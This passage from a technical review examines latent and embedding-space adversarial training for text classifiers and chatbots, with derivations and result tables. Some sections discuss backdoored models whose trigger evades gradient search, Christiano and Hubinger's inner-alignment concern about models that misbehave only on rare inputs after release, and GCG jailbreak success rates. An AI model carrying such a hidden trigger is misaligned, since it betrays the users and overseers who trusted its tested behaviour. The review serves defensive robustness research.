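Once the norm of a shift is limited, also requiring it to be sparse weakens the attack less than the share of excluded entries suggests. For a small shift, the loss rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the norm of the gradient over the entries that the adversary may change. If the adversary picks the tenth of the entries with the largest gradients, this norm is at least $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32 percent, of the full norm. The restriction therefore reduces the rise in the loss by at most about two-thirds, and by much less if a few entries account for most of the gradient's norm. He and colleagues instead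 allow only the last 20 tokens to shift, which limits the perturbation to 4 percent of the vectors in a 512-token text but leaves every entry of those vectors free to change.

If the limits on the perturbation are too loose, the loss under perturbation stays high throughout training because training can't find weights that withstand the shift. A developer can start with tight limits and relax them as the network improves.

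### Origins in image models

Casper and colleagues credit LAT to *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2017), a paper on image classifiers. Its method has no inner loop. At each perturbed layer, it stores the sign of the loss gradient from the previous batch of images, scales it and adds it to the activations of the current batch, so each image gets a shift computed for a different image. The main aim was accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 89.4 percent after training without shifts and 89.5 percent with shifts in only the lowest layers. It rose to 91.3 percent as the shifts extended to deeper layers.

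Layerwise training improved robustness less than training on both unaltered and perturbed images did. Under the largest image perturbation in the comparison, the undefended network classified 34.7 percent of images correctly, the layerwise-trained network 68.4 percent, and the network trained on both kinds of images 77.1 percent. That last network had an advantage because the test used the same kind of perturbation as its training. On unaltered images, the layerwise network led by 91.2 to 88.7 percent.

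Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, examined networks already adversarially trained on images. They measured how far altered images move the activations at each layer, then used PGD to shift those activations directly, with a budget based on that distance. The networks were less accurate under these shifts than on altered images. Accuracy mostly fell as the shifted layer got deeper, but recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

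A network can be robust to small changes in its input but sensitive to small changes in its hidden layers. If the lower part magnifies any small change by a factor of at most $L_f$ and the upper part by at most $L_g$, the whole network magnifies it by at most $L_f L_g$. This product can be small even when $L_g$ is large, as long as $L_f$ is small enough. Tests that perturb only the input may therefore not reveal that the upper part is very sensitive.

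Kumari and colleagues then trained the CIFAR-10 network for two more passes through the data. Accuracy under attack was 47.1 percent with more of the same adversarial training, 47.0 percent with random noise added at a hidden layer, and 53.8 percent with worst-case shifts added there. The worst-case shifts also gave slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images, 87.8 percent against 87.3. On a subset of ImageNet, a larger photo collection, they raised accuracy under attack from 17.5 to 22.0 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.8 to 89.9.

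On CIFAR-10, the benefit of perturbing a layer grew with depth up to a late layer and then declined. In 2026, Merzouk and colleagues found a similar decline toward the output in a chatbot. Perturbing one of four layers, chosen at random for each training step, worked almost as well as perturbing the best single layer and gave 53.5 percent accuracy under attack.

### Perturbing attention

Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, applied adversarial training to the attention step of a bidirectional recurrent network. The network computes a hidden state $h_t$ and a score for each word. A softmax turns the scores into weights $a_t$, and the network classifies the text from the weighted average $\sum_t a_t h_t$. Their method computes the perturbation with a single gradient step, as Miyato and colleagues' method does, but adds it to the scores instead of the word embeddings.

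In this method, the adversary changes the weight given to each hidden state but not the hidden states themselves. In the review sentence about "impossibly contrived situations", it could move weight from "contrived" to "characters", but the result would still be an average of the same vectors.

Kitada and Iyatomi also tried a version that builds the shift at each word from the differences between that word's score and the scores of the other words in the text. They tested both versions on ten datasets, three of which are in the table: SST (sentences from film reviews), IMDB (full reviews) and a question-answering task that requires combining two facts. F1 is a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed and false detections. The last column gives the correlation between a word's attention weight and its importance to the model's prediction, measured by the gradient.

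| Training | SST, F1 | IMDB, F1 | Two-fact questions, accuracy (%) | Correlation on SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.27 | 88.77 | 45.10 | 0.652 |
| Worst-case shifts of embeddings | 79.61 | 89.65 | 79.50 | 0.647 |
| Random shifts of attention scores | 81.90 | 89.79 | 80.60 | 0.531 |
| Worst-case shifts of attention scores | 81.72 | 90.00 | 82.30 | 0.852 |
| Worst-case shifts built from score differences | 82.20 | 90.21 | 85.40 | 0.876 |

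Random shifts account for most of the improvement in accuracy, and on SST they beat the simpler worst-case method. This may be partly because there are few dimensions to shift. An average SST sentence has 18 words and 18 attention scores, so a random shift's component along the worst direction is typically about 24 percent of its length, compared with 3.6 percent for a hidden state of 768 numbers. But random shifts did almost as well on IMDB, where reviews average 171 words and the figure is only 8 percent, so disturbing attention in any direction probably brings most of the gain.

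Searching for the worst-case perturbation did change the attention weights, which came to match gradient-based importance much more closely. Kitada and Iyatomi did not test any of the networks on altered texts, so their results show better accuracy and more readable attention but do not establish robustness.

### Perturbing inputs and weights together

Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *DropAttack*, describe their method as adding perturbations to the input and the hidden layers. In fact, the adversary shifts the word embeddings and the layers' weights, not their hidden states. The objective is

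$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{r_x}\ell(\theta,\,x+M_x\odot r_x)+\max_{r_\theta}\ell(\theta+M_\theta\odot r_\theta,\,x)\Big],$$

where $x$ stands for the embeddings, $r_x$ and $r_\theta$ are the two shifts, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. $M_x$ and $M_\theta$ are random masks of zeros and ones. They cancel part of each shift, so the network faces a different combination at every step.

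A shift in the weights changes the hidden states indirectly. If a layer multiplies its input $v$ by a matrix $W$, and the adversary adds $R$ to that matrix, the output changes from $Wv$ to $Wv+Rv$. But all the texts in a batch share the same $R$, so the adversary can't tailor the shift to each text as it does in latent adversarial training (LAT).

Ni and colleagues tested recurrent networks on IMDB reviews, PHEME tweets classified as rumours or not, and AG News articles in four categories. Input weights act on the incoming word vector, and recurrent weights act on the hidden state carried over from the previous word. The table gives accuracy in percent for different perturbation targets, with the same shift size and mask probability.

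| What the adversary shifts | IMDB | PHEME |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.12 | 84.08 |
| Embeddings | 89.76 | 85.69 |
| Input weights | 89.80 | 83.40 |
| Recurrent weights | 86.64 | 86.00 |
| Embeddings and input weights | 90.21 | 86.74 |
| Embeddings and recurrent weights | 87.90 | 87.14 |

Shifting the recurrent weights alone lowered accuracy on IMDB and raised it on PHEME, and shifting the input weights alone did the opposite. The main results use the best combination for each dataset, so part of the advantage over shifting only the embeddings may come from trying many combinations. On AG News, adding weights to the perturbation targets raised accuracy from 93.35 to 93.37 percent, a difference of one or two articles in a test set of 7,600.

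On IMDB, a version with three gradient steps raised accuracy by 2.1 to 3.4 points at every training-set size from 100 to 40,000 reviews. It reached 83.9 percent with 2,500 reviews, while ordinary training with 5,000 reached 82.6 percent. Ni and colleagues say they were mainly interested in accuracy on new texts and did not test resistance to text attacks.

### Embedding shifts that move the encoder's output

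In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT with embedding-space adversarial training and found that a perturbation applied at the bottom of the network can have most of its effect at the top. They divided the network into the encoder, which produces the final hidden states, and the classification head. On each of four tasks, they recorded how much a perturbation raised the loss and how far it moved the final hidden states, measured by cosine similarity.

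Worst-case shifts raised the loss most on all four tasks. They also moved the final hidden states far on SST-2, which consists of film-review sentences, and MNLI, where the network classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points on SST-2 and 0.9 points on MNLI. On HellaSwag, where the network picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the shifts moved the hidden states no further than random ones did, and accuracy fell from 39.4 to 36.0 percent. Wu and colleagues concluded that the adversary was causing errors in the head while barely disturbing the encoder, so training made the head more robust but did little for the layers below.

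Their remedy, CreAT, gives the adversary a second aim:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(x+\delta,\,y)-\tau\cos\big(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $x$ is again the embeddings, $h$ is the encoder's final output, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the adversary is rewarded for turning that output away from its original direction. With $\tau=0$, the method reduces to ordinary embedding-space training. CreAT perturbs only the embeddings, but it chooses the perturbation according to its effect on the top hidden states. In BERT's lower layers, CreAT and ordinary embedding-space training had similar effects, and CreAT caused larger deviations only in layers 10 to 12.

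CreAT raised BERT's HellaSwag accuracy to 40.5 percent and its average over five harder tasks from 56.3 to 58.3. Ordinary embedding-space training instead lowered BERT's average on those tasks to 55.5. On MNLI the two methods scored almost the same, at 85.3 and 85.2 percent.

The diagnosis only partly explains the pattern across tasks. When the perturbation was chosen only to move the encoder's output, without regard to the loss, MNLI accuracy fell to 83.5 percent, below the 84.3 percent of ordinary training. The HellaSwag result also depends on tuning. Wu and colleagues report that FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues' method, scored 36.6 percent with one step size and 39.8 percent with another.

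Wu and colleagues' study of CreAT included tests on altered texts, unlike the work on attention and on weights. It used AdvGLUE, a benchmark of language tasks with word-level, sentence-level and human-written changes. They continued BERT's pre-training with CreAT and then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, which raised its average accuracy on AdvGLUE from 35.4 to 39.1 percent. The same amount of extra pre-training without an adversary gave 36.4 percent, and fine-tuning the original BERT with FreeLB gave 37.6 percent.

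For DeBERTa-large, a stronger network, CreAT raised the average from 59.1 to 61.1 percent. Accuracy on altered SST-2 sentences rose from 57.9 to 63.5 percent, but accuracy on the inference task RTE fell from 78.9 to 72.0 percent. AdvGLUE is a fixed set of texts, so an attacker who searches for a particular classifier's weak points could cause more errors.

### Noise, mixing and text generators

Some methods change hidden states during training without searching for the worst change. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) presents "Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training", which adds a random shift of normalised size to a hidden layer and trains the network to give its original response. Despite the name, no gradient or search determines the direction of the shift. Other defences add random noise when the classifier is in use.

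Mixing combines the hidden states of two training texts and combines their labels in the same proportions. If the mixture is 70 percent a positive review and 30 percent a negative one, the network is trained to predict 70 percent positive and 30 percent negative. LAT instead keeps the label fixed and searches for the shift in the hidden state that most increases the network's error on that label. Mixing also moves a hidden state only toward those of other real texts, while PGD can move it in any direction.

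An attacker can also search the hidden space of a text generator for sentences that the classifier gets wrong. An autoencoder, for example, compresses a sentence into a vector and reconstructs the sentence from it. The attacker can move that vector a little, decode it into a new sentence and test the classifier on it. In a related approach, *Layer-Wise Perturbations via Sparse Autoencoders for Adversarial Text Generation* (2025) perturbs a language model's hidden layers to produce adversarial texts.

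The result is a text that someone could send, and the classifier processes it from the first layer up. Training on such texts is token-space adversarial training, however the search found them. Someone again has to check the labels, because a decoded sentence may mean something different from the original.

Kumari and colleagues' attack on image classifiers first finds a damaging shift at an inner layer, then adjusts the pixels until the image produces nearly the same activations. On CIFAR-10 it left the network with 47.5 percent accuracy, almost exactly the same as ordinary PGD on the pixels. The pixel adjustment relies on small changes to the input, which are not possible with words.

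## Why training on hidden layers might protect against changed text

LAT prepares a classifier for shifted hidden states, but an attacker sends it changed words. The case for expecting LAT to help against changed words rests on four premises:

1. Containment: every text change the attacker may make moves the hidden representation by no more than ε.
2. Search: PGD finds nearly the worst shift within ε, and training makes the loss under that shift low.
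3. Constant label: the correct label is the same everywhere within ε of the original hidden representation.
4. Generalisation: a low loss around the hidden states of the training texts carries over to new texts.

If all four hold, the classifier labels a new text correctly after any permitted change.

### Why the conclusion follows

Let $x$ be a new text with the correct label $y$, and $x'$ a permitted alteration of it. By containment, $f(x')=f(x)+\delta$ for some $\delta$ no longer than $\varepsilon$. The loss on the altered text therefore can't exceed the worst loss in the region:

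$$\ell\big(g(f(x')),y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),y\big).$$

Suppose training reduces the loss under PGD's shift to at most $c$ on every training text, the true maximum is at most $\eta$ higher, and moving to new texts adds at most $\gamma$. The loss on $x'$ is then at most $c+\eta+\gamma$. With two labels, any loss below $\log 2$, or 0.69, means the network gives $y$ a probability above one half. Since the correct label is constant in the region, $y$ is also correct for $x'$. In the worked example, the worst-case loss was 0.52, which leaves 0.17 for $\eta$ and $\gamma$ together.

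If an altered text still fools the trained classifier, at least one premise of the argument is false, and a developer can narrow down which. If the hidden representation moved by more than ε, the containment premise is false. If it moved by less and the original was a training text, either PGD missed the shift or training did not get the loss down. If the attack works only on new texts, the protection did not generalise. If human readers now give the text a different label, it was not an adversarial example.

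### How far a change of wording moves the hidden states

A developer can check containment for an altered text of the same length as the original by running both through the lower layers and measuring the distance between the outputs, as Kumari and colleagues did for images. Casper and colleagues instead trained with a range of budgets and compared the results. The developer has to take the measurements on the finished network, because training changes the lower layers too. The measurements also cover only the alterations someone has tried, and the 12-word review sentence alone has trillions of versions.

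In the earlier hypothetical case, replacing "totally" with "fully" moves the hidden state by 3ε, or 1.5 in the worked example. If the move is directly toward the boundary between the labels, the margin falls from 1.5 to −1.85 and the predicted label changes. If the move is parallel to the boundary, the margin stays the same. The classifier may keep its label when the synonym is swapped in, but the argument is no reason to expect that it will.

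Containment requires the combined effect of all the swaps in an attack to stay within ε. Suppose three swaps each move the representation by 0.6ε and their effects add. The total is 1.8ε if they all move it in the same direction and about 1.04ε if they move it at right angles to one another, so it exceeds ε in both cases.

Appended tokens cause a different problem because they change the size of the hidden representation. The representation of a 20-token text is a table with 20 rows, and a shift changes the values in that table but not the number of rows. Appending ten tokens makes a table with 30 rows, which no shift of the original can produce.

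In a left-to-right language model, the original 20 rows don't change, but the classification head uses the vector of the last token, which is now one that the attacker wrote. Measuring only the original rows would give a displacement of zero, and containment would appear to hold perfectly even though the head's input had changed. BERT's classification token stays at the front, but attention in the upper layers mixes information from the ten new vectors into it.

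Developers could add filler tokens to the training texts and let the adversary shift the filler's hidden states. An attacker's suffix would then amount to a change at existing positions, though it might still lie further than ε from the filler. He and colleagues shift the last 20 tokens, which is where the attack occurs, but they don't add any new vectors.

### Whether the search finds the worst shift

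PGD follows the gradient, so it can miss damage that doesn't show up in the gradient. We can show this by adding a third number $u$ to the hidden state of the worked example. It is 0 for ordinary texts, and the upper part of the network subtracts $20\max(0,\,u-0.4)$ from the margin. This is a crude model of a backdoor, where $u$ is the internal signal that the trigger is present.

At $u=0$ the gradient with respect to $u$ is exactly zero, so PGD started from there uses its whole budget of 0.5 on the other two numbers. It reaches a margin of 0.38, and the classification is still correct. Shifting $u$ alone by 0.5 would have lowered the margin to −0.5.

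A random starting shift helps only if it puts $u$ above 0.4. If starting points are spread evenly through the permitted region, about 3 percent of them do so in three dimensions. In a hidden state of 768 numbers practically none do, because the shift would need at least 80 percent of the permitted length along one direction, and a random shift typically has 3.6 percent of its length there. So although Zhu and colleagues' 100 PGD runs agreed closely, they could all have missed a small damaging region.

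If the backdoor activated only when $u$ exceeded 3, even a perfect search within the budget would not find it. Containment would fail because the trigger would have to move the hidden state well beyond ε.

### Where the correct label changes

Inserting "not" into "This film is worth seeing" reverses the correct label. Suppose, again as an illustration, that this edit moves the vector passed from BERT's last layer to the head by only 0.4ε. The adversary can then shift the positive review's hidden state exactly onto the negative review's, and LAT trains the network to output "positive" there.

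If the negative sentence is also in the training data, the two requirements conflict. Whatever probability the network gives "positive" at that point, at least one of the two losses is 0.69 or more. If the negative sentence isn't in the data, the network may learn to ignore "not".

The same conflict arises whenever two texts with different labels lie closer together than 2ε, because the regions around them overlap. The budget ε must therefore be at least as large as the largest displacement an attacker can cause without changing the label, and smaller than half the distance between any two texts with different labels. If a synonym moves the state by 3 units and adding "not" moves it by 0.4, ε would have to be both at least 3 and below 0.2, which is impossible. Raising ε to cover the synonym also increases the overlap between the regions around the texts with and without "not".

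Only a different representation can remove the conflict, which is probably the best reason to perturb a hidden layer instead of the embeddings. A word has the same embedding in every context. In networks that Miyato and colleagues trained in the ordinary way or with random perturbations, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good". Pre-training as a language model gives the two words similar embeddings because they can describe the same nouns.

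Higher layers combine each word with its context, and fine-tuning adapts them to the task. In these layers, synonyms may therefore be close together, and a statement may be far from its negation. Adversarial training can help with this. Miyato and colleagues found that it improved the embeddings, and LAT also trains the lower layers, so it can move texts with different labels apart. Whether any layer separates these texts well enough depends on the network and the task.

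Checking the labels of shifted states would require turning them back into text. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) did something similar with an autoencoder for AG News articles. They shifted each article's vector by one gradient step, decoded it into text and gave the text to a separate classifier with an accuracy of 90 percent. After the shift, the classifier labelled 27.7 percent of sports articles "World", but only 2.4 percent of world news "Sport".

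Even without a shift, the decoder turned a report about American cyclists' Olympic medals into one about cricket between India and Australia. One of the shifted texts was still plainly about the Houston Astros baseball team, so the label "World" was wrong. Another, whose label changed from "Sci/Tech" to "World", described an education department's plans for a government research programme, and a human reader might accept either label. Sooksatra and colleagues don't report having people check the labels, so an unknown share of their successes may be texts whose correct label had changed.

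### From training texts to new ones

Training can lower the worst-case loss around the training texts without lowering it around other texts. Miyato and colleagues trained classifiers on IMDB, using 25,000 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled reviews, and measured the loss on test reviews under worst-case shifts of the word embeddings. Adversarial training, which used only the labelled reviews, eventually began to overfit even in resisting perturbations. Virtual adversarial training, which also used the unlabelled reviews, kept the loss low. More texts therefore seem to help, even without labels, though this experiment only tested embeddings in a recurrent network.

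A low average loss on new texts also guarantees less than a low loss on each text. Suppose the average worst-case loss on new texts is 0.1. The loss is never negative, so at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14 percent, of the texts can have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more. If the other premises hold, the classifier is safe on at least about 86 percent of texts, but an attacker who can choose which text to alter will look for one of the others.

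### States that no text produces

With BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ texts of 20 tokens. The hidden representation of such a text contains 15,360 numbers. At 16 bits per number, there are about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of values, so almost none of them is the hidden representation of any 20-token text. Casper and colleagues express this mathematically by saying that the mapping from one layer to the next is usually not surjective, which means that it doesn't reach every possible output.

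A hidden state that no text produces has no correct label to check against. Training gives it the label of the nearby text, and nobody can read the state to judge whether that label fits.

Training on such states arguably wastes capacity. Suppose that every permitted change of wording in the worked example moves the hidden state parallel to the boundary, so no altered text can change the classification. PGD would still push the state toward the boundary, and training would adjust the weights to resist a shift that no attacker can cause, possibly reducing clean accuracy.

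Others see these states as the method's main advantage, because they may expose failures for which nobody has found an input. This view goes back to a 2019 proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) describes and develops it. Christiano and Hubinger are concerned with advanced AI systems in general, and in particular with a model that performs well in training but behaves unacceptably on some input after release. They count honest mistakes as acceptable, so they require less than perfect accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training would look for inputs that cause unacceptable behavior and train the model on them, but this fails if nobody can construct such an input during training.

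Hubinger gives Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody knew the primes in 2019, although anyone given them could check them by multiplication. If a model behaved badly only when its input contained the two primes, no adversary could produce that input during training, but someone might publish the primes after the model's release.

Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe an input instead of supplying one, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. For this approach to work, a good model must be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input without much difficulty, and the adversary must be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if there is one. Some descriptions have to be off limits, because no model could pass if the adversary could specify "inputs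 that would make the model want to kill everyone". Hubinger proposes a more gradual limit, which weights each pseudo-input by how likely it is to occur in use.

A shifted hidden state can serve as a pseudo-input, and Jermyn (2022) presents *Latent Adversarial Training* (LAT) as a form of this relaxed training. The adversary doesn't need the factors if it can put the network into the state that recognising them would produce. Christiano's conditions then come close to the premises above. The network can behave acceptably under every shift only if the budget excludes states where a different label would be right, and the adversary can find a failure only if the failure lies within the budget and PGD can reach it. However, LAT has nothing like Hubinger's weights, so it treats all shifts within ε alike, however unlikely, and ignores larger ones.

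Casper and colleagues apply this reasoning to the networks they trained. They want the model to withstand backdoors, new kinds of attack, and other differences between development and use that nobody can specify in advance. They don't assume that an attacker has access to the hidden states.

The hypothesis behind latent adversarial training (LAT) is that a network's inner layers represent concepts in a more compressed and abstract form than its input does. Shifting these representations could activate the part of the network responsible for a failure, even when searching for a text that does so is impractical. On this account, LAT can cover failures that developers have not identified because it trains the network on hidden states that no text produces.

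They also call attacks on hidden states a relaxation of attacks on the input, and suggest that LAT could therefore support stronger assurances of robustness. Attacks on hidden states are only a relaxation if the permitted shifts include every change that the attacker's texts can cause. Without a budget limiting their size, the shifts would include all of these changes, at least for texts of unchanged length, but then no training can succeed.

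When a budget limits the size of the shifts, the case for LAT depends on the empirical hypothesis that small shifts activate some of the same mechanisms as the real failure, and that training against these shifts weakens those mechanisms. The hypothesis can hold even where containment fails, but it can also be false. In some of Casper and colleagues' runs with a text generator, LAT on data without the trigger entrenched a backdoor further.

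Because their shifted embeddings match no word, Miyato and colleagues described their method in 2016 as "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". The method might still protect against altered texts, even if that was not its purpose. Casper and colleagues accept the same fact, but think that training on impossible states might still be useful against real inputs.

### A theorem about a simplified transformer

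In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) offer what they describe as the first theoretical explanation of why training on shifted embeddings can protect against changed inputs. Their theorem concerns in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

Each prompt contains $N$ examples and a new vector $x_q$. Each example pairs a vector $x_i$ with its answer $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, and the model must predict the answer for $x_q$. The hidden rule $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, and both $w$ and the vectors follow Gaussian distributions. The model multiplies each vector by an embedding matrix $W$ and applies a single attention step without softmax. During training, the adversary shifts the embeddings of the examples, each by at most $\varepsilon$. In the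 test, an attacker shifts the last $M$ example vectors themselves, each by at most $\rho$.

The inner maximisation has no convenient formula here, so Fu and Wang replace the adversarial loss with a larger one that does, and solve the training problem for that. They then prove that the expected error under attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{\left(1+M\rho^2/N^2\right)\sum_i\sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

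The singular values $\sigma_i(W)$ measure how much the trained embedding matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest. The $O$ notation hides constant factors. The first term falls as ε rises, so a larger budget for shifts of the embeddings lowers the bound on the error from shifts of the input.

All four premises hold under the theorem's assumptions, provided that ε is at least $\sigma_{\max}(W)\,\rho$. The embedding is linear, so an input shift of length $\rho$ moves an embedding by at most that amount, which gives containment. The formula for the larger loss replaces PGD. The attacker changes neither the question nor the rule, so the correct answer stays the same. Training minimises the average over all possible prompts, which amounts to unlimited data. The problem of added positions does not arise, because the attacker only changes the last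 $M$ existing examples.

The bound is less informative about the size of the effect. If every singular value stayed at 1, a budget of 1 would halve the first term and a budget of 2 would divide it by 17, while a budget of 0.05 would lower it by less than 0.001 percent. But training produces $W$, so $W$ can change with ε. Doubling $W$ has the same effect on the first term as halving ε, so the scale problem arises here too.

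A falling upper bound also does not prove that the error itself falls. In Fu and Wang's solution, if $W$ is fixed and ε grows without limit, the model's answer to every question approaches zero. Changed examples can then no longer affect the model, but it also no longer solves the task. The constant term in the bound allows for this error.

The theorem doesn't apply to LAT. It covers only shifts of the embeddings, before the model's single attention step, and a model that predicts a number rather than a label. In a real classifier, the perturbed hidden state comes after several nonlinear layers that mix information between tokens, so no linear formula limits how far a new word can move that state. Extending the theorem would require a bound on how much a change in the text can move the hidden state through those layers, and an account of which changes also alter the correct label.

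The bound is small when no singular value of $W$ is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang modified embedding-space adversarial training to penalize variance in the singular values. They tested this on six chatbots under six jailbreak attacks. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which GCG obtained a harmful answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judging model preferred the chatbot's answers to an older model's.

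| Chatbot | GCG success, no defence (%) | Embedding-space training | With the penalty | Win rate, no defence (%) | Embedding-space training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |

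Embedding-space training made all four chatbots much harder to attack with real text, but also much less useful. The penalty recovered a good deal of usefulness for Vicuna and some for Mistral, but lowered Llama-3.1's by another 16 points. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the singular values, because the runs with the penalty also weighted the safety part of the loss at 0.1 instead of 0.5, which could by itself leave a chatbot more useful. When Fu and Wang varied the strength of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0, neither robustness nor usefulness showed a consistent trend. They kept ε at 0.05 throughout, so the experiments don't test the theorem's central prediction that a larger budget gives more protection.

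## What perturbing word embeddings did for accuracy and for robustness

Embedding-space adversarial training is the method most similar to LAT, and researchers have tested it for longer and on more classifiers. Papers credit it with improving both generalisation, meaning accuracy on new, unaltered texts, and robustness, meaning accuracy on texts altered to cause errors. A classifier can improve on one and get worse on the other, so they need to be measured separately.

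### Accuracy on unaltered texts

Miyato and colleagues only measured accuracy. They used a recurrent network pre-trained as a language model, and their baseline already had dropout on the embeddings. The table gives the results on IMDB's 25,000 test reviews.

| Training | Reviews used | Error (%) | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Labelled | 7.39 | – |
| Random shifts | Labelled | 7.20 | 48 |
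| Worst-case shifts | Labelled | 6.21 | 295 |
| Random shifts | Labelled and unlabelled | 6.78 | 153 |
| Virtual adversarial training | Labelled and unlabelled | 5.91 | 370 |

Random shifts produced about a sixth of the improvement that worst-case shifts did with labelled reviews alone, and about two-fifths with unlabelled reviews added. The direction of the shift therefore mattered a good deal, unlike in Kitada and Iyatomi's experiments on attention scores, where random shifts accounted for most of the gain.

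The training also rearranged the word vectors. "Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the baseline, the sixth-nearest after training with random shifts, and the nineteenth-nearest after training with worst-case shifts. A network that has to keep the same prediction when a word's vector moves slightly needs to have words with opposite meanings farther apart.

Perturbing the embeddings did not always improve accuracy. On short film reviews, training with worst-case shifts lowered the error rate from 17.9 to 16.8 percent, but virtual adversarial training raised it to 19.1 percent. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on millions of unlabelled reviews outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 labelled ones, so the network learned to make stable predictions at the expense of correct ones.

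In 2019 Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to transformers. Their method, *FreeLB*, raised BERT-base's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Most of the increase came from a few tasks. Accuracy on RTE rose from 66.4 to 70.1 percent, while the film-review task SST-2 rose only from 93.5 to 93.6 and the paraphrase task MRPC fell from 84.8 to 83.5. For RoBERTa-large, a stronger network, the average rose from 88.5 to 88.8. Zhu and colleagues compared *FreeLB* with other adversarial methods but not with random shifts, so these figures don't show how much of the gain depends on finding the worst direction.

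Zhu and colleagues also measured robustness, but only against shifts of the embeddings. They ran 2,000 PGD steps from each text and recorded how far the loss rose. On CoLA, where the network judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary training and 0.00014 after *FreeLB*. After standard PGD training it was 0.0128, about twenty times worse than after ordinary training.

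An embedding adversary has been described as "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no edit can. This is true only if the perturbation budget is large enough to reach the embeddings of the replacement words. Whether training on smaller shifts protects against word swaps has to be tested by experiment.

### Altered words against altered embeddings

Altinisik and colleagues ran that experiment on BERT in 2022. They fine-tuned it on two collections of film reviews, the long reviews of IMDB and the single sentences of MR, in eight ways:

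- ordinary fine-tuning;
- data augmentation, which adds rewritten texts before training starts. SSMBA masks some words and lets a language model fill them in, and back-translation translates the text into another language and back;
- token-space adversarial training, with altered texts from three attack programs (A2T, a variant called A2T-MLM, and BERT-Attack);
- embedding-space adversarial training with three PGD steps and a budget of 0.003, in one version that raises the loss on the correct label (PGD) and one that, like virtual adversarial training, penalises any change in the prediction (LDS).

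They then attacked each classifier with four word-substitution programs: TextFooler, A2T, BAE and PSO. A2T starts from the word with the largest gradient, BAE masks words and takes replacements from a language model, and PSO searches over combinations of substitutes. The table gives the ASR in percent, for MR first and IMDB second.

| Training | TextFooler | A2T | BAE | PSO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
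| Ordinary | 82.1 / 80.6 | 33.8 / 59.5 | 52.1 / 68.8 | 79.8 / 46.4 | 62.0 / 63.8 |
| SSMBA | 79.8 / 81.3 | 34.2 / 59.2 | 49.2 / 61.5 | 78.1 / 41.8 | 60.3 / 61.0 |
| Back-translation | 72.8 / 45.9 | 30.4 / 36.4 | 47.1 / 41.4 | 75.6 / 42.8 | 56.5 / 41.6 |
| A2T texts | 77.9 / 86.5 | 27.6 / 51.1 | 44.1 / 65.0 | 75.0 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 59.5 |
| A2T-MLM texts | 79.7 / 65.3 | 30.8 / 43.7 | 45.5 / 52.5 | 72.7 / 35.4 | 57.2 / 49.2 |
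| BERT-Attack texts | 79.3 / 72.8 | 26.5 / 49.4 | 44.0 / 57.9 | 74.7 / 30.2 | 56.1 / 52.6 |
| Embeddings, LDS | 88.6 / 91.5 | 22.3 / 56.9 | 55.3 / 66.5 | 79.8 / 70.8 | 61.5 / 71.4 |
| Embeddings, PGD | 87.8 / 94.7 | 20.9 / 43.0 | 52.9 / 61.0 | 80.7 / 66.2 | 60.5 / 66.2 |

On average, perturbing embeddings barely changed robustness on MR and made the IMDB classifier easier to fool than ordinary fine-tuning did. Against TextFooler, it reduced robustness on both datasets. Against A2T, however, the two embedding methods had the lowest ASR of any method on MR, including training on A2T's own texts. A2T chooses its target words using the gradient with respect to the embeddings. Embedding-space training flattens that gradient, so the attack may have chosen worse targets.

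Altinisik and colleagues conclude that token-space training gives the best robustness, but their results only partly support this. On IMDB, plain back-translation, which involves no adversary, had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) by a wide margin. One figure also seems inconsistent with their definition of ASR, which divides by all the samples. The PGD classifier labels 93.8 percent of IMDB reviews correctly, so an attack should flip at most 93.8 percent, yet TextFooler's rate is 94.7 percent. They may have attacked only a subset of the reviews, or counted only the correctly classified ones.

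The order is nearly reversed for accuracy on unaltered texts. Altinisik and colleagues also tested the classifiers on Yelp reviews, which none of the classifiers had been trained on.

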